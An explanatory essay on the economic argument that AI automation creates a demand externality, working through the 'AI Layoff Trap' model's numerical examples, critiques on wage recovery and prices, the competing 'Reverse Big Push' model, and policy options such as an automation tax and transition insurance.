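A firm that cuts jobs usually loses very little of its own sales as a result. For example, a supermarket chain might make a fifth of the grocery sales in its region and lay off 200 people who each earn $60,000 a year. If none of them finds other work and each spends $3,000 a year less on groceries, the region's shops lose $600,000 in sales, of which the chain loses $120,000. If the chain keeps 25% of sales after paying for the goods, it loses $30,000 in profit and saves $12 million in wages. The other $480,000 of lost sales falls on other firms,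 and this loss is called the demand externality. A firm that exports all its software would lose nothing. The main exception is a firm that sells its workers much of what they buy, such as a mining company that owns the only shop in town.

### Ten firms with the same choice

*The AI Layoff Trap*, which Brett Hemenway Falk and Gerry Tsoukalas first released in March 2026, models what happens when every firm in a sector makes this calculation at once.

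There are N identical firms. Each job costs the wage w if a person does it and c if AI does it, so automating a job saves s = w − c. Each further job is harder to hand over than the last, and k measures how quickly the difficulty grows. Displaced workers recover a fraction η of their old wage through new work or benefits, and workers spend a fraction λ of their income on the sector's products. Each automated job therefore reduces the sector's sales by

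ℓ = λ(1 − η)w

All firms sell the same quantity at the same price, so each bears only ℓ/N of that loss. A firm keeps automating until the next job would save no more than it costs in lost sales and added difficulty. The share of jobs each firm automates, and the share that would give the firms the highest total profit, are

each firm's choice = (s − ℓ/N)/k

best for all firms together = (s − ℓ)/k

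Suppose each of ten firms pays a wage of 1 per job, and AI can do the same job for 0.3, so automating a job saves 0.7. Integrating the AI also costs money, rising from 0 for a firm's first job to 1 for its last. Laid-off workers replace 30% of their lost income, and workers spend half their income on the ten firms' products, so each automated job reduces the firms' total sales by 0.35. The firm that automates the job loses only 0.035 of this, and its nine rivals lose the other 0.315. Each firm therefore maximises its own profit by automating 66.5% of its jobs, although their combined profit would be highest if each automated 35%.

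The table shows how one firm's profit changes, per original job and as a fraction of a wage.

| | Other nine automate 35% | Other nine automate 66.5% |
|---|---|---|
| This firm automates 35% | +0.061 | −0.038 |
| This firm automates 66.5% | +0.111 | +0.012 |

Each firm earns about 0.05 more by automating 66.5%, whatever the others do. So they all do, and each gains 0.012 instead of the 0.061 it would gain if they all automated less. Workers' total income falls to about 53% of its original level instead of 76%. Ganz (2026), in *Marx, Keynes, and A.I*, calls this Marx's idea of coercive competition in the language of conventional economics.

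A monopolist would bear the whole loss of sales, so it would automate 35%. With two firms, each would automate 52.5%. With very many, the share approaches 70% and the gain in profit disappears. More expensive AI can leave the firms worse off. If AI costs 70% of the wage, the ten firms would together earn the most by automating nothing, but each automates 26.5% and ends up earning less than before AI.

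### Why a better forecast does not help

The firms in this model already forecast perfectly. An AI manager with the same foresight would work out the table above and still choose 66.5%, because its rivals' layoffs reduce its sales whether or not it cuts jobs itself. In CEO Arena's simulated markets, one model's extra profit similarly came with larger losses for its rivals.

Human managers might earn their firms higher profits without aiming to. If all ten disliked firing people and stopped at 50%, each firm would gain 0.05 per job, about four times what ten strict profit-maximisers would earn. In this model, a manager's reluctance to fire people lowers the firm's own profit but raises the profits of the other firms.

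The outcome depends on whose profit the system maximises. An investor who owned all ten firms and told their AI managers to maximise total profit would get 35% automation. Separate owners would find it harder to coordinate. If only five firms joined an agreement, those five would choose 52.5% and the other five would stay at 66.5%. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas argue that even an agreement among all ten would collapse, because firms cannot observe how much their rivals automate and each gains by cheating. Competition authorities might also object to rivals agreeing on how much to automate.

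### Where the missing wages go

When a firm automates a job in the example, 0.3 of the wage goes to the AI supplier and 0.7 stays with the firm, less the cost of making the change. All of that money is still somebody's income, so demand falls only if the people who receive it spend less of it than the workers did, or spend it on other things.

The basic model assumes that owners spend none of their profit on the sector's products. If they spent half of it on those products, each firm would still automate 63.6%, because most of that spending would go to its rivals.

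The more serious objection is that spending the money elsewhere in the economy may create jobs there. *The AI Layoff Trap* answers that rich households buy luxuries, which mass-market producers cannot quickly switch to making. If the owners save the money instead, interest rates would normally fall until somebody else borrowed and spent it, but this does not happen when rates are already near zero or when the workers' loss of income is permanent. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas accept that without such obstacles the rest of the economy could make up for the lost income, and the effect might disappear.

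The paper's early signs of weak demand are not convincing. It notes that business investment overtook consumer spending as the main contributor to American growth in early 2026, and that households' savings rate fell to 3.6%. But investment also returns income to workers, for example when companies pay people to build data centres. A low savings rate means households are spending most of what they earn.

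*Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets* (Bayraktar, 2026) models a whole economy in which households save and own shares. Automation lowers consumption when it hits low-skilled workers hard, makes it harder for them to move up, wears out existing equipment and pays its profits to a few owners. It raises consumption when productivity gains are larger and ownership is broader. A rough comparison with American data puts the United States near the boundary between lower and higher consumption. Bayraktar chose each scenario's assumptions to show which factors matter, not to make a forecast, but the results suggest that automation could either raise or lower consumption.

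### How much income displaced workers recover

The example is most sensitive to η, the share of their old wage that displaced workers get back.

| Share recovered (η) | Each firm automates | Best for all ten | Change in profit | Change at the best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 65% | 20% | −0.081 | +0.020 |
| 0.3 | 66.5% | 35% | +0.012 | +0.061 |
| 0.75 | 69% | 58% | +0.159 | +0.165 |
| 1 | 70% | 70% | +0.245 | +0.245 |
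| 1.2 | 71% | 80% | +0.316 | +0.320 |

When displaced workers move to better-paid jobs, as in the last row, firms automate too little, because most of the extra spending goes to their rivals.

A recovery rate (η) of 0.3 looks pessimistic. Louis Jacobson, Robert LaLonde and Daniel Sullivan, whose 1993 study the paper cites, found that long-serving workers who left struggling firms had long-term earnings losses averaging 25% a year. That corresponds to a recovery rate of about 0.75, at which firms lose only 0.006 of a wage per job by failing to cooperate. AI might do more damage if it closed off whole occupations at once, since people could not move to a similar job at another firm. The trap is severe only if displaced workers fare much worse than they have in the past.

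λ is also high, since few people spend half their income on the products of ten firms. At λ = 0.1, a more plausible figure for groceries, each firm automates about 69%, while the best level for all ten together is 63%. Other industries lose the rest of the spending, and the ten firms would have no reason to consider that loss even if they acted together. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas therefore think that a single-sector model understates the problem, but this is true only if the income doesn't come back through those other industries.

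So far, too few people have lost jobs to AI to test the effect on demand. The cuts that finance executives expected for 2026 would lower total wages by only about 0.4%, even if nobody who lost a job found other work. *The AI Layoff Trap* proposes looking for mass layoffs that coincide with falling profits, and says it identifies a vulnerability rather than a crisis already under way.

### Lower prices and new work

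Several economists think that falling prices will restore demand. Most were replying to a February 2026 essay by the research firm Citrini, which imagined a spiral of layoffs and falling spending with "no natural brake". In *We don't need to just make up fantasy stories*, the economist Brian Albrecht argues that prices are the brake, since greater supply lowers prices and lower prices attract buyers. According to Fortune (2026), the finance company Citadel similarly argued that cheaper production lets people buy more with their incomes and that higher margins lead firms to reinvest.

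Prices already fall in *The AI Layoff Trap*. If each of the ten firms starts with revenue per job of 1.2 times the wage, and all of them automate 66.5% of their jobs, the price falls by about 19%. The lower price lets the firms sell everything they make, but it does not restore their revenue. It also helps customers who still have their incomes, a gain that the model's profit and wage figures leave out.

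The model also keeps total spending on the sector the same however cheap its products become. This rules out the scale effect, which let the 100-person firm in the earlier worked example hire. In an extension, AI does more work per task than a person, but the extra output only moves customers from one firm to another. If AI produced 10% more per task, each firm would automate about 74% of its tasks, while the best share for all ten firms would stay at 35%. The result could be quite different for a sector that attracted spending from elsewhere as its products got cheaper.

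The economic historian Robert Skidelsky (2019) argued that where a few firms dominate a market, they may keep their savings as profit rather than pass them on, and that the transition to new work may take decades. The first point is weaker for a firm facing elastic demand, since such a firm makes more profit by lowering its price. The second is harder to dismiss, since even Tyler Cowen, an economist who expects no mass unemployment, thinks that AI will change most jobs and that adjusting will be the hard part, according to Fortune (2026).

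Falling wages can also make it worthwhile for firms to keep people. If wages fell by 20% in the example, each firm would automate about 47% instead of 66.5%. *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* (2026) assumes that wages adjust until everybody has work, so automation moves people between sectors and never reduces total employment. Its model therefore cannot show whether AI causes unemployment. *The AI Layoff Trap* has the opposite weakness, because it assumes that displaced workers lose a fixed share of their income.

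### When keeping staff can also be stable

Banerjee and Wang (2026) give the closest reply to the paper in *The Reverse Big Push*. They agree that layoffs reduce other firms' sales but dispute that cutting jobs is always a firm's best choice. They consider local service firms, such as law offices and design studios, that all use AI already. A firm with a full team has a large fixed payroll but keeps more of each dollar of sales. An automated firm has a small payroll but pays an AI supplier outside the region for each piece of work.

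In an invented example, a full team costs $1 million a year, and automation cuts payroll to $400,000. After AI fees, the firm keeps 80 cents of each dollar of sales with the full team and 60 cents with automation. Workers spend two-thirds of their wages locally, and the firms' owners live elsewhere.

| | Sales per firm | Profit with a full team | Profit if automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| All other firms keep their teams | $3.2 million | $1.56 million | $1.52 million |
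| All other firms automate | $2.8 million | $1.24 million | $1.28 million |

If the other firms keep their teams, this firm keeps its team too. If they automate, it also automates, although every firm would earn $280,000 more if they all kept their teams. The gap remains even if local people own the firms, because the AI fees still leave the region.

Forecasts do matter here. Banerjee and Wang find that firms starting with the same workforce rebuild their teams if they expect demand to grow and automate if they expect it to shrink. If AI managers all ran on the same model, they might share a forecast, and a shared forecast of a slump would be self-fulfilling. A shared forecast of growth could save the teams. Which economic model fits depends on whether human workers add enough to a service that customers will pay for them. That might be true of a law office but probably isn't true of a warehouse.

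### Taxing automation

*The AI Layoff Trap* proposes a tax on each automated job equal to the loss it causes other firms, ℓ(1 − 1/N). In the example, the tax is 0.315 of a wage and lowers the share of jobs each firm automates to 35%. The other policies the paper considers are less effective. A tax on profits takes the same share whatever the firm does, so the most profitable choice doesn't change. A universal basic income raises every firm's sales by a fixed amount and might attract new firms, which would make the problem slightly worse. Retraining workers and giving them shares would each help only partly.

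Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas argue that correcting the problem would benefit owners as well as workers, but whether the tax benefits both depends on who gets the revenue. If the government kept the revenue, each firm would end up 0.049 of a wage per job worse off than before AI. If the government returned it to the firms in equal amounts, each would gain the full 0.061. They think it more natural to spend the money on displaced workers. If these workers received all of it in cash, each firm would gain only about 0.004, compared with 0.012 without a tax, so owners would have good reason to oppose the tax.

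The tax is also hard to collect. An authority would need to know how many jobs each firm had automated, but firms don't have to explain why they leave posts empty. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas suggest using payroll and purchasing records, but these might look much the same for a firm that buys AI to help its staff as for one that buys it to replace them. Firms could also move the work abroad, which would require something like the border charges used in carbon policy. And if displaced workers moved to better jobs, the right policy would be a subsidy instead.

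Banerjee and Wang suggest that automated firms make payments to firms that keep their teams, much as carmakers in California that sell few electric cars buy credits from those that sell more. The payments would need no public money and would end once firms had rebuilt their teams. This works only if full teams are profitable once every firm has them. If automating is always the better choice for each firm, the payments would have to continue.

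Another approach is to insure workers whose jobs AI disrupts, as Litan proposes in *A detailed, affordable plan for transition insurance in the AI era*. This would raise η without anyone having to define an automated job. In the example, raising η from 0.3 to 0.75 would add about 0.15 of a wage per job to profits, before the cost of the insurance. Firms would automate slightly more, but their layoffs would do much less harm.
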